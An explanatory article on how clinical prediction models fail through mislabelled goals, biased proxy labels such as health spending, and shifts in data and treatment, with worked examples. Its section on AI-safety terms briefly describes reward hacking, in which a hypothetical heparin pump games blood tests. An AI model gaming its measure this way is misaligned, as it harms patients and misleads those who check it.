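# Objective mismatch and distribution shift in clinical prediction models

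## What a clinical prediction model is and where its goal is fixed

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's recorded data into an estimated risk of a stated outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now. Prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen later, as the Framingham score does for cardiovascular disease and FRAX does for fractures. Researchers publish thousands of clinical prediction models a year. Older models are mostly regression equations, while many newer ones use machine learning, which finds the relation between inputs and outcome in large sets of records. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for the field, describes their main use as supporting decisions such as whether to order more tests or start a treatment.

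A clinical prediction model can predict well and still fail its purpose, because someone acts on its estimate. Objective mismatch is a difference between what a model is optimised for and what its users want to improve or find. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Both stem from choices people make outside the algorithm itself. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) puts those choices first in its 13-step guide, advising developers to settle the target population, outcome, setting, user and decision before they work with any data.

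### One alert from start to finish

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In November 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina switched on Sepsis Watch, an alert system for it. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how the hospital built it, in enough detail to see who decided what. (They give no results for patients, so the paper is evidence about the decisions and not about the benefit.)

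The project's clinicians and managers first chose to cover adults in the emergency department, because hospital records showed that 68% of sepsis occurred within 24 hours of arrival there. The model follows each patient from triage until discharge, death or transfer to intensive care, and the developers left out patients who went straight to surgery. Its scores are therefore estimates for adults who come in through one emergency department, and there is no evidence behind them for patients already in intensive care.

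Clinicians and data scientists then chose the predictors, the inputs from which the model computes a risk. These included fixed facts, such as age and existing illnesses, and changing ones, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given. Some predictors record staff actions, such as whether anyone has given antibiotics or measured lactate, a blood marker that doctors check when they suspect sepsis. Such predictors improved performance in the team's earlier work. They also make the score depend on the habits of Duke's staff, since a lactate test carries the same information only while staff order it for the same reasons.

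The label is the recorded quantity a model is trained to predict, and choosing it fixes the model's goal more than any other step. The clinicians on the team wrote computable criteria for sepsis, with a time window and a cut-off for each data element. They aligned these with SEP-1, the measure the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid uses to check whether hospitals complete set sepsis treatments within three and six hours. Duke was doing poorly on SEP-1, which was then moving towards public reporting. The team rejected a newer bedside score, partly because SEP-1 did not use it and partly because it is bad at identifying patients before they develop sepsis. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, another study of the same programme, the model estimates the chance that a patient will meet the criteria within the next four hours. The hospital wanted better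 care and fewer deaths, but the model was trained to predict whether a patient's record would meet a definition of sepsis.

Statisticians and data scientists then trained a deep-learning model on 42,000 inpatient encounters. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predicted risks fit the labels as closely as possible, by some measure of misfit. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, name the negative log-likelihood as a measure that developers often use. For a patient with predicted risk *p*, the penalty is

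- −ln(*p*) if the patient has the label,
- −ln(1 − *p*) if the patient does not.

A predicted risk of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total log loss if the patient has the label and 2.30 if the patient does not. A predicted risk of 0.1 for a patient with the label also adds 2.30, so a confident miss counts the same as a confident false alarm, even if the two errors affect patients differently. The formula uses only the predicted risk and the label, so it doesn't account for treatable infections that the label's criteria miss or for patients at another hospital.

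The model outputs a risk score between 0 and 1, which the system updates every hour. The earlier choices determine what the score means. If the model is accurate, a score of 0.3 means that about 30 in 100 Duke emergency patients with similar records would meet the criteria within four hours.

Someone then has to set the threshold, the predicted risk above which an alert fires. At Duke, the clinical leaders cared most about the number of alerts and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis. The project settled on up to four high-risk alerts an hour as the right load for one nurse, and the leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the setting. The threshold therefore depended partly on one nurse's capacity, which affected how many septic patients the system might miss.

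Earlier alerts at Duke had worn out staff without improving outcomes, so the new ones went to rapid response nurses, who saw them as coloured cards on a tablet. On an average day, the cards showed about 7 patients at high risk and about 14 who already met the criteria. The nurse phoned the emergency physician about each patient, who went on the treatment list only after the attending physician had independently reviewed and confirmed the case. In the system that *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* evaluates, nurses instead decide for themselves whether to pass an alert on, and they passed on about 55%.

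### The performance measures on 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs such a model on 1,000 patients, and 100 of them turn out to have the outcome. To keep the arithmetic short, we let the model give only four different risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 495 |
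| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 20%, the alert fires for the 200 patients in the top two rows. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 780 of 900, or 87%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 80 of 200, or 40%, so three alerts in five are false. Van Calster and colleagues consider PPV more clinically relevant because sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which is not yet known when the alert fires.

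All three change with the threshold. At a 5% threshold, the alert catches 95 of the 100 patients but fires 500 times, so PPV drops to 19%. At 60%, it fires 100 times with a PPV of 60% but misses 40 patients.

AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so it does not depend on a threshold. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The patient with the outcome has the higher score in 80,000 of them, counting each tie as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

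Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The invented model is calibrated in every row of the table. For example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the hospital divided every risk in the table by 100, the sickest group would have a predicted risk of 0.6% and no alert would fire at any of the thresholds above, but the AUROC would still be 0.89.

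Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC was 0.91, but the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

### Three meanings of "cost"

The word "cost" turns up in three places along the path from label to action, with a different meaning in each.

The label can be the amount of money spent on a patient's care, as in a risk score that predicted spending in order to find patients with medical need. A developer who does this treats high spending as a sign of illness, and the amount has no bearing on how bad an error would be.

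Error cost is the harm, in any unit, assigned to a false alarm or a missed case, and it belongs in the choice of threshold. In *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, Turney represents it as a matrix with a row for each predicted class, a column for each true class and a penalty in each cell. For an alert, normally only the cells for false alarms and missed cases matter. If both hold a 1, the total is the number of errors, so anyone who ranks models by accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. Turney adds that the penalty can vary from case to case. A missed diagnosis may do more harm in an elderly patient, and an alarm that comes too late for anyone to respond is useless.

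The price of a test affects which predictors a hospital can supply. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of multiple sclerosis models in which 44 of 75 relied on predictors that ordinary hospitals and primary care are unlikely to measure. Turney points out that nobody can rationally say whether a blood test is worth paying for without knowing how serious a wrong classification would be. The price of an unnecessary treatment can also be part of the harm from a false alarm, but it is rarely all of it, because the patient also bears the side effects.

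### Three gaps that a high AUROC leaves hidden

At Duke, separate decisions determined the label, the source of the training data and the threshold. Any one of these can be wrong for the purpose even when the other two are right. The label may differ from the intended outcome, the data may come from a different hospital than the one using the model, and the threshold may reflect a different trade-off between missed cases and false alarms than the person who has to decide would make.

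Developers usually report an AUROC on held-out data, which are records they set aside before training the model on the rest. Collins and colleagues call this internal validation, since the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. It guards against a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it was not meant to expose any of these gaps and cannot do so.

Held-out patients are labeled the same way as the training patients, so testing on them can only show how well the model reproduces that label. If a careful chart review of the 1,000 invented patients found that 30 of the 100 who met the sepsis criteria had no infection, and that 30 others had an infection the criteria missed, the reported AUROC would still be 0.89, because it is calculated from the original labels. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic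 fairness in healthcare*, argues that the problem remains even when every label is correct. Doctors typically want to know what would happen to different patients under the same care, whereas labels record what did happen under the care each patient got. According to Tal, accuracy measured against labels therefore overstates the accuracy that matters to decision-makers.

Held-out records cannot show how a model's performance differs between hospitals, because they come from the same wards, laboratories and ordering habits as the training records. Measuring that variation requires testing the model elsewhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model across four US health systems. Testing at a second hospital still does not check the label if the test uses the same one.

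AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it cannot show which one to use. In the table, it is 0.89 both for a hospital that accepts 405 false alarms to miss only 5 patients and for one that misses 40 patients to have only 40 false alarms. Clinicians' preferences do vary this much. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries at what risk of malignancy ADNEX should lead to advanced surgery, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful.

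Reporting calibration as well helps with the distorted risks described earlier, but it does not show whether using the model benefits patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can make patients worse off even if it keeps strong discrimination (a high AUROC) or good calibration after a hospital starts using it. This can happen when decisions based on the model's predictions help cause the predicted outcomes.

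### Terms from AI safety

Medicine took some of its vocabulary for these failures from AI safety research. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) applied terms from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), a paper about autonomous systems, to clinical software. It sorted the dangers into short-, medium- and long-term ones. The first short-term danger it lists is "distributional shift", which it defines broadly as a mismatch between training and operation that may come from a biased training set, change over time or use in a different population. The term was still in use in 2025, when *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues) explained it with an imaginary infection model trained on young, healthy patients at a private clinic and then adopted by a public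 hospital with much sicker patients.

Challen and colleagues also list "insensitivity to impact", meaning predictions that ignore how false positives and false negatives affect patients. They cite a comparison of dermatologists with an image classifier. The dermatologists tended to call doubtful moles malignant. This caution lowered their measured accuracy, but Challen and colleagues regard it as critical for safety. Insensitivity to impact is largely the same problem as a threshold that doesn't match how the decision-maker weighs errors.

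Their scheme has no comparable entry for a label that differs from the intended outcome. The closest is "reward hacking", in which a system that keeps learning finds an unexpected way to score well on a proxy for its goal. Their example is an automated pump for heparin, a blood thinner, that produces good readings whenever someone takes a blood test but poor control between tests. They class the problem as long-term and, for medicine in 2019, still theoretical. This classification understates the problem. A model that is trained once and never updated cannot learn to exploit a proxy, but if its label is a poor proxy, it predicts the wrong outcome from its first day in use.

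## Health spending as a stand-in for medical need

The best-documented poor proxy in medicine is health spending, the label used in a commercial risk score that US health systems relied on to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the score's input data, the label, the scores themselves and the patients' later records, which outside researchers rarely get for a vendor's product.

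High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. They are expensive, so health systems rely heavily on scores to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received extra information from their records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

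The algorithm computes the score from a year of insurance claims, which include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed spending, but it does not use race. Its label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The stated goal is to find patients with complex health needs. Spending is therefore a proxy label, meaning it stands in for the intended outcome, health need, which nobody records directly.

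### One test, run on health and on spending

The study covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Black patients contributed 11,929 patient-years (one patient's data for one calendar year) and White patients contributed 88,080. All had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the US public programme mainly for older people.

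Obermeyer and colleagues treated the score as unbiased if Black and White patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here E is an average, Y is the outcome, R is the score, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. This is a test of calibration by race. It can be run with different outcomes as Y, and the researchers ran it once with health and once with spending.

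| Outcome among patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black and White patients with the same risk score had roughly equal health spending, but at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions. Diagnosis counts depend partly on who gets to see a doctor, so laboratory results and vital signs are a useful second check. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, 0.6 points higher. They also had worse kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

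Anyone who tested the score only against its own label, health spending, would have approved it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 ethics paper, argues that the model would also have passed a conventional validity check, because spending reliably measures how much care people use.

The two results fit together because spending differed between equally ill Black and white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, average annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for white patients. Among those with the same specific illnesses, it was $1,144 lower. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency care and dialysis. Their average spending was higher overall, at $8,442 against $7,540, but they also had more chronic conditions, averaging 1.9 against 1.2. Obermeyer and colleagues did not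 test the causes, but they point to barriers that insurance does not remove, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' dealings with doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

To show the effect on programme places, the researchers simulated a score with no health gap. They replaced White patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast for an improved model, because the simulation used illness recorded in the same year the score was supposed to predict. It also moved up only Black patients, even though some sicker White patients had fallen below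 the cut-off too.

### Why a perfect prediction of spending still ranks need wrongly

Suppose patients A and B have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. A lives near the hospital, sees two specialists and will incur $12,000 in health spending next year. B cannot easily leave work for appointments and will incur $7,000. A perfect model of spending would predict these amounts. If the programme enrols everyone above $10,000, A gets a nurse and B does not. A third patient with only two of the conditions and $9,000 of spending would also rank above B. More data and better algorithms cannot fix this ranking, because the model would have to get at least one spending figure wrong to rank A and B equally, as their need warrants.

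This is an example of label bias, which Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) define in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* as systematic error in measuring an outcome that nobody observes directly. The error in the hospital's data was systematic because the difference between spending and need varied with race. If spending had differed from need only by chance, the differences would tend to cancel out over many patients, and a model trained on spending would still rank patients by need in roughly the right order.

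*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a more formal criterion for proxies that are partly caused by the intended outcome, as spending is by need. Such a proxy is unbiased between two groups if, among people with the same true outcome, knowing a person's group does not help predict the proxy. If chronic conditions are a fair measure of need, spending fails this criterion because of the $1,801 difference.

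A limitation is that Mhasawade and colleagues can detect a biased proxy only by comparing it with an unbiased one, and they assume that the count of chronic conditions is unbiased. Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells risk scores, noted in 2020 that people on low incomes may struggle to get care, so their conditions never appear in claims. The count would then understate their need too, and the true gap at a given score could be larger than the one in the table.

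Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, found that the score under-predicted illness for the sickest patients, Black and White alike, even though the programme was meant for them. They used synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They converted the score into a predicted amount of chronic illness and grouped patients whose records pointed to similar outcomes. They detected no error overall, because over-prediction among everyone else offset the under-prediction in the sickest third of patient-years. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it.

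### How extra predictors can make the ranking worse

Developers often give a model every predictor they have, assuming that useful information helps and useless information does no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this assumption can be wrong under label bias.

Patients A and B have the same diagnoses, so a model that uses only diagnoses predicts $9,500 in spending for each. Both predictions are off by $2,500, but they correctly rank the two patients as equally in need. If the developer adds last year's spending as a predictor, the model picks up that A tends to spend more than B, and it predicts $12,000 for A and $7,000 for B. These predictions match the patients' spending exactly, but they wrongly rank A as needing more care than B.

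The general result compares two models trained on the proxy. Let *Y* be need, *Y′* spending, *X* the predictors already in use and *Z* the extra ones. The small model predicts E[*Y′* | *X*]. The large model predicts E[*Y′* | *X*, *Z*], written *Ŷ* below. The large model's mean squared error on need, minus the small model's, equals

(E[Var(*Y′* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y′* | *X*, *Z*)]) − 2 E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

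The bracket is how much the extra predictors improve the prediction of spending, and it can't be negative. The covariance measures whether, among patients who look alike on *X*, the large model gives higher predictions to those with greater need. If the covariance is zero or negative, the large model predicts need no better, and it does worse whenever the two models' predictions differ.

The formula requires need and spending to be on one scale, so suppose that $9,500 is the right amount of care for both A and B. The improvement on spending is 2,500², or 6.25 million squared dollars. The covariance is zero because A and B need the same care, so the error on need rises by the full 6.25 million. The formula also implies that a predictor with some information about need can still make predictions of need worse, because the large model has lower error on need only if twice the covariance exceeds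 the improvement on spending.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for a single extra predictor that enters the model linearly. Developers should leave the predictor out if, among people alike on everything else in the model, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. In their main example, from criminal justice, two people have the same number of past arrests, but the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences. Living in such a neighbourhood therefore predicts more future arrests but less future crime. The usual advice to include every predictor remains sound when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise.

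Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tried the idea on the synthetic care-management records. They built two models to predict future spending. The large one used all 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the small one used only the 128 that described current health. For each model, they counted the selected patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The small model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

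This makes dropping predictors a simple remedy for a health system that has only spending data to train on, though the evidence comes from one synthetic dataset. A developer also cannot confirm from spending data alone that a given predictor should be dropped, because that depends on how the predictor relates to need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small subset of people, too few to train a model but enough to choose its predictors. Milliman, a vendor, similarly wrote that past procedures and past spending do not always improve performance and may introduce bias.

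A developer might add race as a predictor with good intentions. Using the same synthetic records, Mhasawade and colleagues first trained a model to predict spending without race. At a given score, White patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race removed the difference in spending at the 55th percentile, the cut-off for referral to a doctor, so the model looked fair when judged by spending, its label. But the gap in chronic conditions widened, because the model had lowered Black patients' scores to match their lower spending.

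### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the more direct remedy by training three new models on two-thirds of their data, all in the same way and without race as an input. One predicted total spending, one avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. In the remaining third of the data, they looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The three middle columns below give these patients' share of all spending or all conditions.

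| Label | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly by the usual standards, so a developer who compared the labels only on predictive performance would have had little reason to think that the choice mattered much. When the label changes from total spending to chronic conditions, the top group accounts for 4.4 percentage points less of the spending and 4.3 points more of the illness, but the share of Black patients in that group nearly doubles.

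After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted spending, keeping the sample, predictors and training procedure the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health and the test measured health. However, the change required no special fairness method, and the new label still included spending.

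*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure called AEquity that a health system could use to check whether a label is suspect before training a model. It compares how readily an algorithm learns from the data of different groups. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52) when the label was total spending. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. AEquity therefore separated the two labels correctly, but this was a well-known case in which the answer was already public.

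### When spending is the right label

The score is part of Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which is owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company demanding that it show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

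Whether a label is wrong depends on what the prediction is for, and some uses require predicting spending. Medicare pays private insurers in advance for each member they cover. It adjusts the payment for the member's expected spending so that insurers don't profit by attracting healthy people. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes the formula as predicting spending from demographic characteristics and diagnoses. Spending is close to the intended outcome here, although a formula fitted to past spending would also carry forward any past shortfall in care.

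Obermeyer and colleagues grant that spending was a reasonable choice for care management too, since these programmes exist partly to save money. But a programme can save money only on treatment that better care would have made unnecessary. They note that care management works mainly by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable spending is therefore the better label even for an institution whose only aim is to save money. In the table above, the patients selected by the model trained on avoidable spending account for 21.5% of that spending, against 18.7% for the model trained on total spending. The model trained on avoidable spending also selects about 50% more Black patients.

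Patients with very high bills may be a poor source of savings for another reason. *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims* (2025), a commentary on 13.1 million people in Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, compared high-cost patients with a "rising-risk" group. In 2019, spending on the high-cost patients fell by 41.6%, largely through regression to the mean, since a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually expensive one. Spending on the rising-risk group rose by 98.5%. This is evidence against enrolling people because of last year's bills, but weaker evidence against using a model that predicts next year's, since a good model would anticipate some of the fall.

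In a statement carried by a 2019 news report that the AI Incident Database preserves, Optum also called the study's conclusion misleading, arguing that the spending model was only one of many inputs and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The study's data suggest that doctors corrected very little for the spending label, although they had the opportunity. The hospital's programme enrolled 1.3% of patient-years, and 19.2% of those were for Black patients. Drawing patients at random from the same score levels would have given 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

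### Whether the neediest patients benefit most

Using illness instead of spending to select patients still relies on an assumption about who benefits. Health systems ought to know how much each patient would gain from enrolling in a programme, which requires comparing the patient's future with and without it. Obermeyer and colleagues say that health systems avoid this harder question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

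The patients who are sickest or have the highest predicted spending are not always those whom care management can help most. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who is extremely ill but whom a care coordinator can do little to help for now. A patient who has just started insulin may have modest predicted spending but a great deal to gain. Trials of care management have produced mixed results. Sheth and colleagues cite randomised evaluations in California, Tennessee and Philadelphia that found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays, and one of the Camden Coalition programme that found none. They suggest that differences in who gets enrolled may partly explain the mixed results.

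Their own study compared two ways of ordering the same kind of list for 9,266 adults on Medicaid in Washington State, all from the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics continued to contact patients in order of risk. From September 2024, the other group contacted them in order of predicted benefit, meaning the estimated fall in visits if the patient took part. The care teams did not know which method had produced their lists. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 patients per month relative to those that kept the old order (95% confidence interval 72.0 to 113.0).

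That is a large effect from reordering a list, and it needs confirmation. Managers assigned clinics to the two methods by operational readiness rather than at random. Waymark, which runs the programme and earns its income from reductions in visits, employs some of the researchers. Both methods worked only within the high-risk group, so the study does not show whether patients outside it would have gained more. Neither method ranked patients by illness. The result does challenge the idea that the highest-risk patients within the high-risk group should always come first.

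The approach dates back to at least 2018, when *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* described a move towards it in North Carolina under the name "impactability". *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* (2022) adopted it because there was little evidence that ordinary case management saves money.

Predicting benefit is still subject to label bias, because someone must decide what counts as a benefit. If the label is money saved, patient B is again at a disadvantage. B uses little care now, so there is little spending to reduce. A programme that finally got B to a specialist would increase spending, so a success for the patient would be recorded as a failure. Sheth and colleagues used visits rather than dollars, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because people who have trouble reaching a hospital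 also make fewer visits.

### Labels in use in 2025 and 2026

Obermeyer and colleagues ended by saying that they and the manufacturer aimed to include better health measures in a future version, and that other vendors might follow. It is hard for outsiders to check whether that happened because most of these algorithms are proprietary. Indirect evidence suggests that spending remains a common label. Sheth and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Medicaid programmes typically choose patients by using scores that predict future spending or emergency and hospital use.

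*Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to address disparities in care by predicting spending more accurately and equitably, especially for high-need patients. If equally ill groups still generate unequal spending, greater accuracy for each group could preserve the disparity or widen it, as adding race did in the synthetic records. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) reports that new models using demographic and social data as well as claims found 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for older methods. Those added predictors can reveal who has trouble getting care, but the share of high-cost patients found doesn't show whether the models used them to find need or to predict that need would go untreated.

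## Labels that record what clinicians did

Developers who reject spending as a label usually use diagnosis or death instead. Clinicians' decisions affect these labels too. A diagnosis enters the record only if someone looks for the disease, and whether a patient dies depends partly on treatment. A model trained on these labels therefore reflects the care patients received as well as their illness.

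### Strokes that nobody looked for

A doctor in an emergency department wants to know which patients are having a stroke. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, examine how hospital data represent strokes. A stroke appears in the data only if the patient has symptoms and seeks care, and a doctor tests for stroke and records the diagnosis. A stroke patient who stays at home with a weak arm, or whom a doctor sends home with a diagnosis of migraine, therefore counts as someone without a stroke.

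Anything that makes people more likely to seek care or get tested will therefore help predict the label, even if it doesn't affect the brain. A recent screening appointment could raise a patient's predicted risk of stroke only because patients who get screened tend to see doctors often. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that health data measure both predictors and labels imperfectly, so the predictors can have the same defect.

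Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients come in with dizziness, and 50 patients in each group are having a stroke. Doctors scan most of the first group and find 45 of the strokes. They scan fewer people in the second group and find 25. A model that perfectly fits labels based on these diagnoses predicts a stroke risk of 4.5% for the first group and 2.5% for the second. If the hospital then scans only patients with a predicted risk above 3%, nobody in the second group gets a scan, although stroke is equally common in both. The new records would contain even fewer of the second group's strokes, so retraining on them would lower that group's predicted risk further.

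Philip and Ozkaya (2024) report in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, a working paper on Florida, that doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less. A model trained on the diagnoses from those visits would tend to underestimate Black patients' risk.

Clinicians can also record too many diagnoses. Appukutty, Skolarus and colleagues raise this possibility, particularly for younger patients, in *Increasing false positive diagnoses may lead to overestimation of stroke incidence* (2021). In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that physicians both overtest and undertest for heart attacks. A developer therefore cannot correct the label by raising every group's rate by the same factor.

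The usual correction is chart review, in which clinicians reread the notes and decide what each patient had. It can catch coding errors, including those in the billing codes that some sepsis models use as labels. It is much less effective at finding missed strokes, because the notes contain little evidence for a reviewer to use if nobody examined the patient properly.

Philip and Ozkaya instead use later records to find strokes that doctors first misdiagnosed. This works if the patient returns to a hospital whose records the researchers hold, and if the stroke had already begun at the first visit. A patient who never returns remains labeled healthy. If the people doctors test least are also the least likely to return, the corrected label keeps part of the original bias.

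Testing a random sample of patients, whether or not a doctor suspects a stroke, would avoid that problem. The resulting labels would come close to what the referring physician wants, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of Tal's argument, describes as the diagnosis in a world where every patient has timely and accurate tests. However, many people would have a scan they did not need, and the labels would still contain any errors made by the test. A small sample would be enough to apply Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule for dropping predictors. The rule would exclude past screening if, among otherwise similar patients, it was associated with more recorded strokes but fewer actual ones.

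### How treatment made asthma look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

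The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides, that they may also have reached a doctor sooner. But the project's aim was to use the predictions to decide who should be admitted to hospital, and the rule was dangerous for that purpose.

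Some invented numbers show how this happens.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, standard care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Asthma, all | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| No asthma, standard care | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Under standard care, 20% of patients with asthma die, compared with 10% of the others. A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma predicts a 6.5% risk of death for those who do and 10% for those who don't. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated. If the hospital reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 8%, patients with asthma will no longer receive it. Assuming the 20% death rate applies to all of them, 200 of every 1,000 will die instead of 65.

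Testing on held-out records doesn't reveal this problem, because the patients in them received the same care. A model without the asthma pattern would probably score slightly worse on those records. In the 1990s, the researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma problem, but they decided against the neural networks because they worried about patterns they had not found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked low-risk. The researchers went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could change the weight by hand.

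Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so readability did not reduce accuracy on these data. The model again gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a scientific meeting, adds heart disease and notes that the rules from the 1990s had missed both heart disease and chest pain. Earlier and more aggressive care is a plausible reason, which Caruana and colleagues suspected but did not test.

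The same model also predicted a lower risk for patients who had no test result for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function. Doctors presumably skip that test in patients who look well. Like the lactate orders at Duke, the missing result is informative only as long as doctors' ordering habits stay the same.

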